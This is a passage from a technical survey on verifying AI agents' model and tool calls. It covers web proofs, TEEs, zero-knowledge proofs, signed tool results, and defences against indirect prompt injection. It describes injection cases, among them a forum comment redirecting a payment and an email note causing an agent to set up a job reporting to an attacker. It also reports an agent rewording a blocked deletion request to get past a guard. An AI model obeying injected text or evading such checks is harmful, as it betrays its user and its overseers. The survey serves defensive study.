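In TLSNotary, the agent and the notary must prepare their joint computation for the largest amount of data the connection may carry, and the work increases in proportion to that amount. At first, the designers opened one connection for a whole conversation, which took 9.8 seconds to prepare for six rounds, the most their notary could handle. They then switched to a new connection for each round. While the agent waits for one reply, it prepares larger connections for the next requests. The part of this work done while the model is responding adds no delay, but a fast model leaves less time for it.

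By the 32nd round, web proofs added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for every model in the test. The relative slowdown varies much more because some direct calls take longer than others, and five extra seconds matter less when a reply takes 4.6 seconds than when it takes 0.75. The comparison also somewhat overstates the slowdown in late rounds because it uses the time of a short direct call, and a direct call with 47,000 bytes of history would probably take longer.

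The designers describe the overhead of web proofs as "typically under 3×". In the 32nd round, only Claude Sonnet stayed below that, but the figure fits whole conversations better. With an ordinary notary, 32 rounds with Claude Haiku took 136 seconds, 2.4 times as long as 32 short direct calls (about 58 seconds). With a notary inside a TEE, the 32 rounds took 152 seconds. If the delay for the Mistral models grew evenly from the first round to the last, their conversations would have taken four to five times as long as direct calls.

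The overhead depends on the amount of text and the distance to the notary, so it hardly matters to the results that these models are now more than a year old. The short messages are a bigger limitation, because an agent that reads whole web pages could pass the 64 KB limit with its second request. The designers suggest summarizing older parts of the conversation to keep requests short. But a dishonest host could use a summary to leave out inconvenient parts, so the summary would have to come from a model call with its own proof.

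### A trading agent with two kinds of proof

VeriTrade is a cryptocurrency trading agent built to test the VET framework in practice. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to buy or sell, and the agent places the order on the exchange CoW Swap. VeriTrade publishes a trace with each decision, and anyone can compare the trace with the agent's identity document.

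The agent fetches market data through a TEE relay because the data is public and only its integrity matters. Its calls to Claude contain the password for the model service and may contain the owner's trading strategy. The designers chose web proofs for these calls so that no relay would handle the password or the strategy as plain text.

Over 20 runs of each option, a decision took an average of 4.20 seconds with a TEE relay for the model call and 5.80 seconds with a web proof. An agent that trades a few times a day can easily wait the extra 1.6 seconds.

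VeriTrade's traces depend on both proofs, so someone who extracted the relay's signing key could send Claude false prices and still publish a valid trace.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) also uses a TEE, but runs the agent's program inside it. The program's code is public, so anyone can see which services it calls and how it checks their certificates. Remote attestation then shows that this code produced the output. In tests with the open-source agent OpenClaw and the model GPT-5.1, checking the proof caught every attack. The agent does not need a notary for each call, but its whole record depends on the security of the chip.

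### What a dishonest host can still do

VET does not prevent a host from replaying an old proof, such as one from a dry day last month. Its designers suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or having the agent include in its requests values from a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers.

A host can also choose which outputs to show. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model recommends a refusal in only 5% of runs. If the insurer runs the agent 20 times, the chance of getting at least one refusal is

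1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The insurer can then publish that run with valid proofs and delete the others. Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution* describes a product that makes a web proof for each important call and checks that the agent took every required step in the right order, such as reading a price before trading. This check catches skipped steps but doesn't reveal extra runs the host hides. The two parties could prevent extra runs by agreeing that the agent may run only once per claim and having someone other than the insurer start it.

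The third weakness is the notary, because anyone who stole its signing key could sign invented conversations with any model or website. VET's designers propose splitting the notary's role among several organizations. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) describes this as not yet practical and suggests separate signatures from several notaries instead. But each notary would need its own session, and a language model may answer differently in each one.

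VET also assumes that the remote services are honest. A web proof identifies the domain that sent an answer, but not the model that wrote it. If the insurer used the shadow API that sold a small model as GPT-5, the request would name GPT-5, the response would really come from that API, and every check would succeed. The GPT-4o test has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It used a service called RedPill, so a web proof of that call identifies RedPill as the sender, not OpenAI.

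A signature from the service would not remove this assumption. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed model responses, does not claim to prove which model weights produced an answer or whether the service added hidden prompts. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) deals with routers, which see each conversation in plain text and can replace the provider's response without the agent noticing. The paper proposes running routers inside TEEs so that agents can check their code. The agent would still have to trust the model provider behind the router.

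### A recording without a witness

Binding Agent ID, which appeared in the same month as VET, also assumes that an attacker may control the agent's machine. Lin and colleagues use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program and proves that it turned a given input into a given output. A hash of the program's code is part of the agent's identity, so a host that changed the code could not produce a valid proof. Each proof also checks the one before it, so the last proof covers every turn of the conversation in the right order.

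The researchers tested the system on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. Proving one turn took 38 to 40 seconds. Checking the proof took 43 milliseconds after the first turn and 93 milliseconds after the third. The proof grew from 737 KB to 1,236 KB over those three turns, although the paper's appendix describes the proof size as constant.

Lin and colleagues recognize that a zkVM cannot determine where its input came from. They try to solve this without a notary or relay by giving the zkVM the agent's own recording of each TLS session, along with the session keys.

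The insurer can therefore forge the model's answer just as the farmer forged "62 mm". If the insurer replaces "Pay" with "Refuse" in the recording, all the zkVM's checks still pass, and later proofs build on the forged answer.

An attacker who controls the machine where the session key is could forge the recording without breaking TLS's cryptography. Lin and colleagues include this attacker in their threat model, but their argument that forgery would require breaking the cryptography holds only for an outsider who does not have the key. The recording also has no witness, and TLSNotary points out that one cannot be added after the session ends.

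The operator's face check seems to have a similar gap. Before the agent starts, the zkVM proves that a new photo of the agent's owner resembles a stored one. It compares two lists of numbers that represent the faces. Both lists are private inputs from the agent's machine, so a host that can read the stored list could submit it twice and get a perfect match without a new photo.

The rest of the design could still be useful if a notary took part in each connection. The zkVM could then check the notary's signature instead of an unwitnessed recording, and the final proof would show that the answers came from the named services and that the agent's program handled them correctly. In VET, the verifier checks the program's handling of the answers by rebuilding the requests itself, which takes much less computation but requires access to more of the conversation.

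### Proving the model's computation

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a dishonest model provider, which VET does not. Such a provider could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It could also invent the results of tools it runs on its own servers, such as a built-in web search, because the user sees only what the provider sends back.

In zkAgent, the provider makes a zero-knowledge proof that the model produced the text. The proof covers the whole calculation, from turning the input into numbers to choosing each token (a word or part of a word). Each tool result needs its own proof, either a web proof for website data or a zkVM proof for program output. The system combines all these proofs into one.

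A model writes one token at a time, and proving each step separately would repeat a lot of work. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the provider prove a single pass over the finished text. They consider transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) whose prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it. The single pass therefore gives the same prediction at every position as the original step-by-step run, and the proof shows that each token is the one the model would have produced there.

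Making the proof for a 512-token text from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes. This was 767 times as fast as the best earlier system. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, compared with more than an hour for the earlier system. In a test with a coding assistant, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check.

Other systems have since proved larger models:

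- Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. By dividing the work among several machines, they reached 1,855 tokens per minute.
- *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model, 341 times as long as running the model without a proof. The proof system was zkLLM, which, according to Gailly and colleagues, covers only certain parts of the calculation.
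- In August 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100 graphics processor. The consultancy noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company had not named its proof system or published an analysis of its soundness, so outsiders could not judge how hard its proofs are to forge.

In December 2025, VET described such proofs as practical only for models about the size of GPT-2. That estimate was out of date within a year. But a farmer or an insurer still cannot add such a proof to an existing model service, because only the provider has the model's weights. The provider would have to publish a commitment to the weights and spend extra computing power on every proof. An insurer using a web proof needs only a notary and a few more seconds.

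With a zkAgent proof, the farmer no longer has to trust the provider to run the right model. He still needs a notary to witness the connection to the weather site. If the provider fetches the rainfall figure, it holds the session key and could forge the site's response, just as the insurer could. The notary must therefore be independent of both the provider and the insurer.

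## Signed tool results and registries of sources, 2026

An agent that gets web data through a tool has verified only the tool's server. If the insurer's agent asks a weather tool for the day's rainfall in Ashby, a web proof could show the farmer which server answered, but not where the tool's operator got the figure. The agent would receive the same "12 mm" whether the operator read the weather site a minute ago, used a copy saved last week, or had a language model guess.

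### Semantic laundering

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) introduced the term "semantic laundering" for the mistake of trusting data because it came through a trusted tool. They say a claim has warrant if accepted rules of inference connect it to observations. Semantic laundering happens when a system treats a weakly warranted claim as strongly warranted after it passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, even though no observation or validated rule was added along the way.

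In Romanchuk and Bondar's main example, an agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is itself a language model. The tool returns "High risk", the agent's program records this as an observation, as it does other tool results, and the agent treats it as a fact in its reasoning. To prevent this, they propose sorting tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and databases, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which a program should never record as observations. *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) proposes related rules for what an agent may assert, depending on what its claim is based on.

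The classes don't fit every tool; a search tool that fetches a page and summarizes it is both an observer and a generator. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that a better model cannot solve the problem, but this follows from their definition of warrant, which excludes a tool's track record. A model that has judged risk correctly 95 times out of 100 gives its user some reason to believe it. Their argument is more convincing for audits. If the farmer asked why the agent refused his claim, the insurer could only answer that the tool had recommended refusal.

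### One certified call

Two months later, *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposed a way to trace tool results to known institutions. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which carries no IETF endorsement. The draft expired on 2 September 2026, and Bondar does not appear to have published a later version.

The design copies the website certificate system. A root authority certifies domain authorities, each responsible for a field of knowledge such as pharmacology or meteorology. A domain authority audits a source and signs a certificate that links the source's public key to its field and to the basis of its standing, such as a legal mandate. Certificates should last no more than a year, and renewal requires a new audit. A program called the provenance layer sits between the agent and every outside source.

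If the weather site joined, a call would go like this:

1. The agent writes its query and picks a nonce, here a random number of at least 16 bytes that it uses only once. The provenance layer records both.
2. The layer finds the weather site in a registry of certified sources and checks that its certificate is still valid.
3. The layer forwards the query, the nonce and the agent's identifier to the site.
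4. The site looks up the rainfall, gets the time from a trusted clock and computes

   signature = Sign(K, H(query || response || time || nonce || agent identity)),

   where K is its private key, H is a hash function and || joins the fields together.
5. The layer checks the signature with the site's public key.
6. It bundles the signed answer with the site's certificate and the chain of certificates up to the root.
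7. It adds the query, the answer and the bundle to a log, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before.
8. It delivers the answer and the bundle to the agent. If the signature check failed in step 5, it logs the failure and the agent never sees the answer.

Each of the five signed fields stops a different attack:

| Signed field | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|
| Query | Presenting a wetter town's figure as Ashby's |
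| Response | Changing 12 to 62 |
| Time | Telling an auditor that last month's answer is today's |
| Nonce | Replaying an old answer to a new query |
| Agent identity | Giving one agent an answer meant for another |

Each field starts with its length so that a forger can't reuse a signature by moving characters from one field to the next. Without the lengths, a query ending in "day=1" and the response "12" would produce the same string as a query ending in "day=11" and the response "2". A signature on 12 mm for the first of the month would then also be valid for 2 mm on the eleventh.

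The signed time shows when the site answered, not when anyone read the rain gauge. RFC 9421 already lets a site sign much the same information, so the main addition is the certificate of the site's standing.

The log offers less protection than the signatures, which prevent the insurer from changing 62 to 12 in a signed answer. If the insurer runs the provenance layer, it can delete an inconvenient log entry and recompute all the later hashes, because computing them requires no secret key. An auditor could detect this only if someone outside the company had saved the latest hash before the deletion. Bondar recommends publishing the latest hash periodically but does not require it.

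### Four levels of assurance

Bondar divides adoption into four Warrant Attestation Levels (WAL):

| Level | What the source must do | What the agent's operator must do | Minimum level for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | Nothing | Nothing | Exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | Nothing | Log each source's identity and response | General information retrieval |
| WAL-2 | Pass an audit, get a certificate and sign its responses | Check the signatures | Business intelligence |
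| WAL-3 | The same as for WAL-2 | Send all outside data through the provenance layer, keep the chained log and guard against agents certifying their own claims | Medical decision support, legal research, financial trading |

WAL-1 helps an operator trace its own mistakes, but it gives the farmer no proof because the insurer writes the log. At WAL-3 the agent cannot use an uncertified source, which would at first rule out nearly the whole web. The draft also requires agents to sign their queries at this level, but its procedure for a call does not include that signature.

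### Certifying sources or content

Bondar argues that authorities should certify sources because nobody can reliably certify content at scale. A content checker would have to split the content into claims, put each one into a standard form and judge it. With enough claims, the judging would become a formality, and the label "certified" would give weak claims the same false authority that tools give them now. Certifying a source requires an audit at registration but no judgement of individual answers.

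Labels can mislead even when the source is certified. Bondar opens the draft with an agent that receives data from a retracted study through a trusted interface, and later lists PubMed, an index of medical papers, as a possible certified source. If PubMed signed its record of a retracted study, every check would succeed. PubMed marks retractions, but the agent would still have to notice the mark. Bondar's formal definition of laundering excludes this case because it covers only data that no institution has signed.

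Bondar also gives every valid answer the source's full standing in its field, so a weather service's forecast for next month would rank as high as yesterday's gauge reading. Elsewhere, the draft treats the source's standing as only an upper limit, which makes more sense, but someone would have to look at the content to decide how far below the limit an answer belongs.

Some content checks require little judgement. A program can reject a negative rainfall figure or compare Ashby's gauge with those in neighbouring towns. Bondar's argument shows that a content checker can be fooled, but its checks can still be useful. The insurer would do best to use a signature to establish who reported the figure and a comparison with other gauges to catch a broken one.

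### An agent that cites itself

An agent's own guess can also become certified data if it passes through a certified source. Suppose the weather site accepts readings from outsiders, and the insurer's agent has an account there. The agent estimates Ashby's rainfall at 12 mm, posts the estimate and later requests the figure from the site. The site returns "12 mm" with a valid signature, and the provenance layer certifies it.

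Bondar tested for this loop with TLA+, a language for describing systems, and a model checker that explores the states a system can reach. When agents could write to a source, the checker found a three-step loop in which an agent generated a claim, wrote it to the source and read it back as certified. When agents could not write to sources or influence them in any other way, the checker explored 286 states and found no loop. The second result follows almost directly from its assumption, since an agent with no influence over a source cannot plant a claim there.

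The assumption is hard to meet. It requires that the agent does not control any certified source, cannot write to one, and cannot influence the systems that supply one with data. An operator can give its agent read-only accounts, but an agent that publishes a report on the web may still influence a news index where it has no account.

Bondar's two alternatives are to give no warrant to data when the agent that wrote it reads it back, or to have an institution review agents' contributions before the source serves them with a certificate. The no-warrant rule requires the source to record who wrote each entry. As worded, it covers only the agent that wrote the entry, so two agents belonging to the insurer could each have the other's estimates certified. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to all agents under the same operator.

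### Who would run the authorities

Bondar suggests that a consortium or standards body run the root authority, but does not say who would pay for it. Domain authorities would have a harder job than the organizations that certify websites. Software can check whether someone controls a domain name, but people have to decide whether an institution deserves standing in medicine or law, where respected institutions often disagree. An authority could also revoke a certificate because a source's standing had changed, which would give the authority considerable power over what WAL-3 agents can read.

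In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) warns that commercial authorities that vouch for records of tool calls could bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid. Authorities that depended on fees from the sources they audit would also have a reason to be lenient, and Bondar's design does not protect against an authority that colludes with a source.

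Signing would take sources little computing power. Bondar says Ed25519, one of the two permitted signature methods, can produce about 70,000 signatures per second. But sources would have to pay for audits and protect their keys, and they would face the same liability that discourages websites from signing. Public agencies that already have a duty to publish data seem most likely to join, along with data vendors whose customers would pay for signed answers. Bondar's sample hierarchy contains only American public services, including the national weather agency's data service.

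The farmer and the insurer may not need an authority. Their policy already names a weather site they agreed on, so they only need its public key. A registry would be more useful to an agent that has to choose between sources its operator has never heard of.

### When a document is cut up and summarized

Language models rarely receive a whole document, even a certified one. Many systems cut documents into chunks and convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding and gives them to the model, which writes an answer.

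A signature on a whole document cannot verify a single chunk of it. If the publisher signed the root of a Merkle tree of paragraphs, an unaltered paragraph could carry its own proof, much as TLS-N lets a client reveal part of a session. This cannot work for a summary, because the publisher never signed the summary's words. Bondar's log would keep the signed original so that an auditor could compare it with the summary. For an answer that draws on several sources, the draft assigns the standing of the weakest source. But if the agent added two certified rainfall figures incorrectly, the wrong total would still have high standing.

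Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, designed a protocol for content licensing that records what happens at each stage. An AI platform gets a licence for a page from a broker, which enters the transaction in a ledger. The platform shows the licence to the publisher and receives the page. It then signs a record when it

- fetches the page,
- cuts it into chunks,
- computes an embedding for a chunk,
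- retrieves a chunk to answer a question,
- cites the content in its final answer.

Each record contains the licence's transaction number and a fingerprint of the content at that stage. The broker keeps the ledger in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root, so an auditor can confirm that a transaction is in the ledger and that nobody has changed it since.

These records become harder to verify as the content is transformed. An auditor who has the text of the page can check that a chunk really comes from it. Checking an embedding requires running the same model on the same chunk. The citation record shows only that the platform reported citing the page. If the page reads "12 mm today; the record is 62 mm", an answer could cite it to claim that 62 mm of rain fell today, and all five records would still be valid.

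A platform can also leave records out. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could fetch a page under a licence and secretly copy the text into a separate system for training models. They rely on contracts and audit rights to deter this, and users must trust the broker.

The broker checks publishers by fetching a sample of pages itself, 5% by default, and comparing each page's hash with the hashes that the publisher and the platform reported. A publisher that reports a false hash n times is caught with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which exceeds one half after 14 false reports. The check works for news articles but not for pages that change between visits, such as those showing live rainfall readings.

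*ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that manages the documents agents use and tracks which documents informed a particular AI interaction, who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them since.

### Evidence for MCP tool calls

Agents can reach *ContextNest* and many other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. The current version, from July 2026, does not provide signed results. According to the MCP changelog (2026), servers should identify themselves in the metadata of each result, but an agent has to trust this self-description.

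Signed tool results do not seem to be coming soon. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November schedules the next version for 30 March 2027. Its priorities include identities for agents and a redesigned format for tool results, but not signatures on those results. No title on the project's list of accepted and final proposals mentions signing them either.

Some products and preview software already produce evidence about tool calls. Siddique describes cMCP, an open-source gateway in developer preview that runs inside a TEE. It checks each call against a written policy, then signs a record of which tools the agent called and the result of each check. An outsider can verify the record without trusting the agent's operator. By default, the gateway signs one record per session, but operators can set it to sign one per call. The record does not yet cover the tool server's response, so it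 could prove that the insurer's agent called the weather tool but not where the tool got the 12 mm figure.

The identity company Vouched sells a product that covers the response itself. According to its *Audit trails* page, Vouched attaches a signed proof to the metadata of each tool result. Anyone with the signer's public key can check the proof later. The proof does not disrupt existing MCP software, which ignores metadata it does not recognize.

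Other signatures can be verified only by parties that hold a secret key. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification, for example, authenticates messages with HMAC, a keyed hash like the tag on a TLS record. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that two of the four vendors it examined, Anthropic and Google's Vertex AI, sign their models' tool calls. This lets the provider detect tampering with a call but does not give outsiders proof. The survey concludes that evidence third parties can verify would need further specification.

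Several other designs remain proposals:

- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, would add signatures to individual MCP messages and to the descriptions of tools. The second version of this Internet-Draft appeared in August.
- *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) would have an agent check a signed document about a tool server before using it. This vouches for the server and leaves its results unsigned.
- SEP-2787, a proposed MCP extension, defines a signed record of a tool call. Draft code from the developer vaaraio, *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation* (2026), labels the facts in a record by their source.
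- *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) would record the tool's name, the decision about the call and the time, but not the content of the request. This protects privacy, but a receipt of this kind could not settle whether the tool returned 12 or 62.
- *XAIP Receipts* (2026) would identify a call's inputs and outputs without disclosing them, and the caller could add its own signature. If the insurer's agent and the tool both signed, neither could later substitute a different figure without the other's help.

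Bondar proposes that MCP servers sign their responses, but the signature may identify the wrong party. If an outside company runs the server for a weather tool, the signature identifies that company and not the weather site. The company would also have to pass on the site's own signature, which it could include in the result's metadata.

The agent would then have to reject any figures from the weather site that arrive unsigned. Otherwise, the company could change 12 to 62 and leave the signature out. The agent therefore needs to know in advance that the site signs its figures.

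## Genuine data that still misleads an agent, 2025 to 2026

Suppose the farmer finds a second-hand rain gauge for $80 on a farming forum. He asks his shopping agent to read the listing, which includes the seller's account number, and pay the seller. Below the listing, a stranger has posted a comment that looks like a notice to automated buyers and gives a different account number. The agent reads the whole page and pays the stranger.

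A web proof of this page would be valid, since the forum's certificate is genuine and a notary that took part in the session could truthfully sign that the forum's server sent the page. If the forum signed its pages, the signature would cover both the listing and the comment. The agent has correctly identified the domain that sent the text, but it has confused two people who wrote parts of it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces such attacks to the way applications give a language model the developer's instructions and text from the web in one natural-language input, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites real cases in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led agents to leak login codes and credit card numbers.

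One defence is to scan the text for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can reword the comment. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) contrasts this with provenance tracking, in which the agent's software labels whatever a tool returns as untrusted and prevents it from triggering sensitive actions. Labels can limit what a comment makes the agent do, but they are less useful against data that misleads without giving instructions, such as fake reviews or the manipulated prices in the Mango Markets case.

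### Labels that follow the data

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, give formal rules for such labels. They consider agents that run all the time and remember what they read, so a stranger's text may cause harm weeks later. When an item arrives, the software records its channel, its sender and the device it came from. Anything the agent derives from several items gets all of their labels. If L(b) is the set of sources behind item b, then

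L(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = L(b₁) ∪ … ∪ L(bₙ),

where f can be any operation, such as summarizing a page or writing a payment order. The rule comes from Denning's 1976 model of secure information flow. In the forum example, it gives these labels:

| Item | Sources in its label |
|---|---|
| The farmer's request | Farmer |
| The listing | Seller |
| The comment | Stranger |
| The agent's summary of the page | Seller, stranger |
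| The payment order | Farmer, seller, stranger |

Rewording does not remove a label, so a claim cannot gain standing by passing through a tool, as it does in semantic laundering.

Let T be the set of sources that the farmer trusts. The software allows an action α only if

L(α) ⊆ T, or the farmer has approved exactly this action.

The stranger is not in T, so the payment stops, however persuasive the comment is. The farmer can still approve it on a separate device that shows the amount and the account. His approval contains a hash of the action's details, expires after a set time and works only once. The language model cannot access the channel that carries approvals, so the comment cannot make it forge one.

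Warning the model is not enough, so the check has to run outside it. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model a security warning and a stored note from an attacker's email. The note described a daily "health check" and included the attacker's web address. When the owner then asked for the health check from the email, the model set up a scheduled job that reported to the attacker in 19 of 20 trials. The result is less surprising because the owner had asked for the job, but he had not chosen the address.

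Maloyan and Namiot prove that their check allows an action only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved it. The proof depends on seven assumptions, and one of the most demanding is that everything the agent reads or writes passes through the labelling software. Their test code covers five of the ten necessary checkpoints, and they have not yet measured how often the check blocks legitimate work.

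It would probably do so often. The software cannot determine which parts of the model's input influenced it, so it treats everything the model has read since the session began as an influence. After visiting the forum, the agent would need approval even to pay the farmer's electricity bill.

### AGATE: the origin of data and of authority

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks separately who authorized an action and where its data came from. Authority can come only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the agent's host program records. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes, allows three uses and applies only to the exact details of the request. If the stranger claimed in the comment that the farmer had already approved the new account, AGATE would not count that as an approval.

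For the second check, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments of what the agent reads. Before a tool call sends data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with those fragments. If it finds a match, it applies the operator's rule for that source and destination, without using a language model to make the decision.

The researchers collected 153 attack-chain records, each of which describes an attack they tried on an agent. The collection includes attacks that agents refused, and it does not measure how many AGATE can stop. It does show how agents behave without the defence:

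- Of 47 direct instructions to misuse a tool, 40 led the agent to call a tool.
- When the wording revealed the attack, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs (26%).
- When routine wording hid the attack in the structure of the task, they carried it out in 23 of 52 runs (44%). These were different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the whole increase.

The evidence on AGATE's protection comes from 12 simulated business tasks, such as issuing refunds and deleting mail. Agents called the targeted tool with the targeted recipient in all 12 tasks on a platform where AGATE could only record violations, and in two on a platform where it could block calls. The platforms differ in other ways, so the results don't show that AGATE caused the whole difference.

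One of those two calls was a legitimate message, but the other was a real failure. AGATE blocked a request to delete mail permanently, and the agent rewrote the request and got it through. AGATE recognizes data by its text, so a rewrite can break the link to the source, whereas the union rule would have kept the label.

AGATE also blocked at least one step in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight blocks, five stopped legitimate reuse of a file's content, two happened because AGATE mixed up files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. The researchers did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result. They removed four other false alarms by checking only the fields that send data, not the agent's description of what it was doing.

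### Drawing boundaries within a page

A single label for the whole forum page cannot separate the listing from the comment. Web pages also contain material from many other companies. A browser tracks which site each document came from, but if an advertiser's script adds a button to the forum's page, the browser treats the button as the forum's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that relying on the document's site to identify the source missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

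His system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element of the page, and then plans the agent's actions in three steps:

1. It shows the language model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the operations chosen so far. The model doesn't see the text of any other element.
2. The model decides whether to click, type into or select that element.
3. Ordinary software checks that the element permits the action, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

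A note in an advertisement cannot make the agent click the forum's payment button, because the note is not in the model's input when the agent decides whether to click.

Iqbal compared INTACT with an ordinary planner that reads the whole page at once. He inserted attacks into 1,091 real pages and told the model to behave as if it had been compromised.

| | Ordinary planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
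| Attacks that got through the planner | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| Harmless plans judged appropriate | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Harmless plans judged inappropriate | 4.9% | 10% |
| Median planning time | 2.5 s | 83.2 s |
| Median cost per task | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |

The attacks that got through INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Most of them led the model to click an attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like a normal part of a form.

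On 3.7% of the tasks, only the ordinary planner produced an appropriate plan. Iqbal uses this figure as his estimate of lost usefulness, but a language model judged the plans and nobody carried them out. He estimates that running more of the model calls in parallel would cut the median planning time to 12.5 seconds.

INTACT would handle the forum page less well, because it trusts whatever the site itself serves, including members' comments. If the stranger's comment contained a payment link, INTACT would treat the link as the forum's and could click it without asking. INTACT also can't copy an account number from the listing into a payment form elsewhere on the page, so the farmer would have to include the number in his request.

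Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, distrust anything the site's owner cannot vouch for, including comments and reviews. The agent sees a placeholder instead of the text and can ask a second, isolated model questions about it. The answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so it cannot contain a written instruction.

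None of the attacks tested succeeded, and the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of an unprotected agent. But an account number can pass as an ordinary number, so an agent that asked about the comment instead of the listing could still get the stranger's account. The method also depends on accurate boundaries, and Iqbal notes that one mislabelled element raised the attack rate from 0% to 6%.

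*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort content by type of author: the site's developers, its users, sellers it hosts, and outside parties. It removes content the task does not need and restricts what the agent can click. This cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. It does not protect against attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires. The forum comment could be such an attack, because the farmer's agent needs to read members' posts and make a payment.

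### Marking origin inside the model

Those defences restrict what a model sees or what its output can do. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, change how the model processes its input. Their provenance-aware transformer assigns every token to one of four "rings":

- Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions.
- Ring 1 is for the model's own output.
- Ring 2 is for the user's input and other permitted content.
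- Ring 3 is for untrusted outside content.

The application assigns the rings, and the model adds a learned signal for the ring to each token's usual representation.

The main protection is in attention, the process by which a transformer decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. For current token i and earlier token j, the score is

a_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d + B(r_i, r_j).

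The first term is the usual score, which measures how well two lists of d numbers match. The second, B, depends only on the tokens' rings. When a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to one in ring 3, B is set to −δ, a large negative number, at the start of training. The model converts scores to weights with an exponential function, so this multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ), relative to the others. If δ were 10, the relative weight would fall to about 1/22,000 of its value without B.

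The researchers tested the design on four small open models. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Original model | Provenance-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| New examples similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| Three other sets of attacks | 17.2–24.1% | 0–0.03% |
| Two attacks designed with full access to the model | 48.4–50.7% | 1.4–1.6% |

When the researchers turned off the attention term, the attack success rate on the three other sets rose to between 68% and 90%, so most of the protection comes from that term.

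The usefulness test used a language model to compare the modified models' answers to general requests with the originals' answers. A score of 50% means equal quality. Three models scored between 48.8% and 60.9%, but Mistral 7B scored 42.7%.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models can use a web page. In the training data and the matching test, the researchers put the injected instruction in ring 3 and the surrounding document in ring 2. A real application can identify a page as web content, but usually can't identify which sentence is the attack. If it put the whole forum page in ring 3, the model would largely ignore the listing along with the comment. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that ring 3 suppresses legitimate content too, and suggest adding separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents.

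### When strict labels block honest work

The farmer wants his agent to take the seller's account number from the forum, but a strict label blocks that number as well as the stranger's. Asking him to approve every payment would protect him only if he read each request carefully. With INTACT, 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks would have needed no consent, partly because it treats everything a site serves as trusted.

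*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a better compromise by restricting where an agent can get details that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each of these details, and these rules stay fixed for the rest of the task. When the agent tries to make the payment, ordinary software checks that the account number appears in full in text from a permitted source. The agent can still read everything else on the page.

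ROPE requires that nobody can forge a source (integrity) and that the user chose it (authorization). A signed advertisement has integrity, but ROPE does not allow the agent to act on it if the user never asked for it. If the farmer names the seller in his request, and the forum's software returns each post with a verified author, ROPE can accept the account number in the seller's post and reject the one in the comment.

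In a difficult set of tests called AgentDyn, ROPE held attack success to 0.2–0.3% across four models. Agents using it completed up to 84% as many harmless tasks as agents without a defence. With GPT-4o-mini, agents completed 36.7% of these tasks using ROPE, 46.7% with no defence, and 18.3% using DRIFT, the best of the earlier defences.

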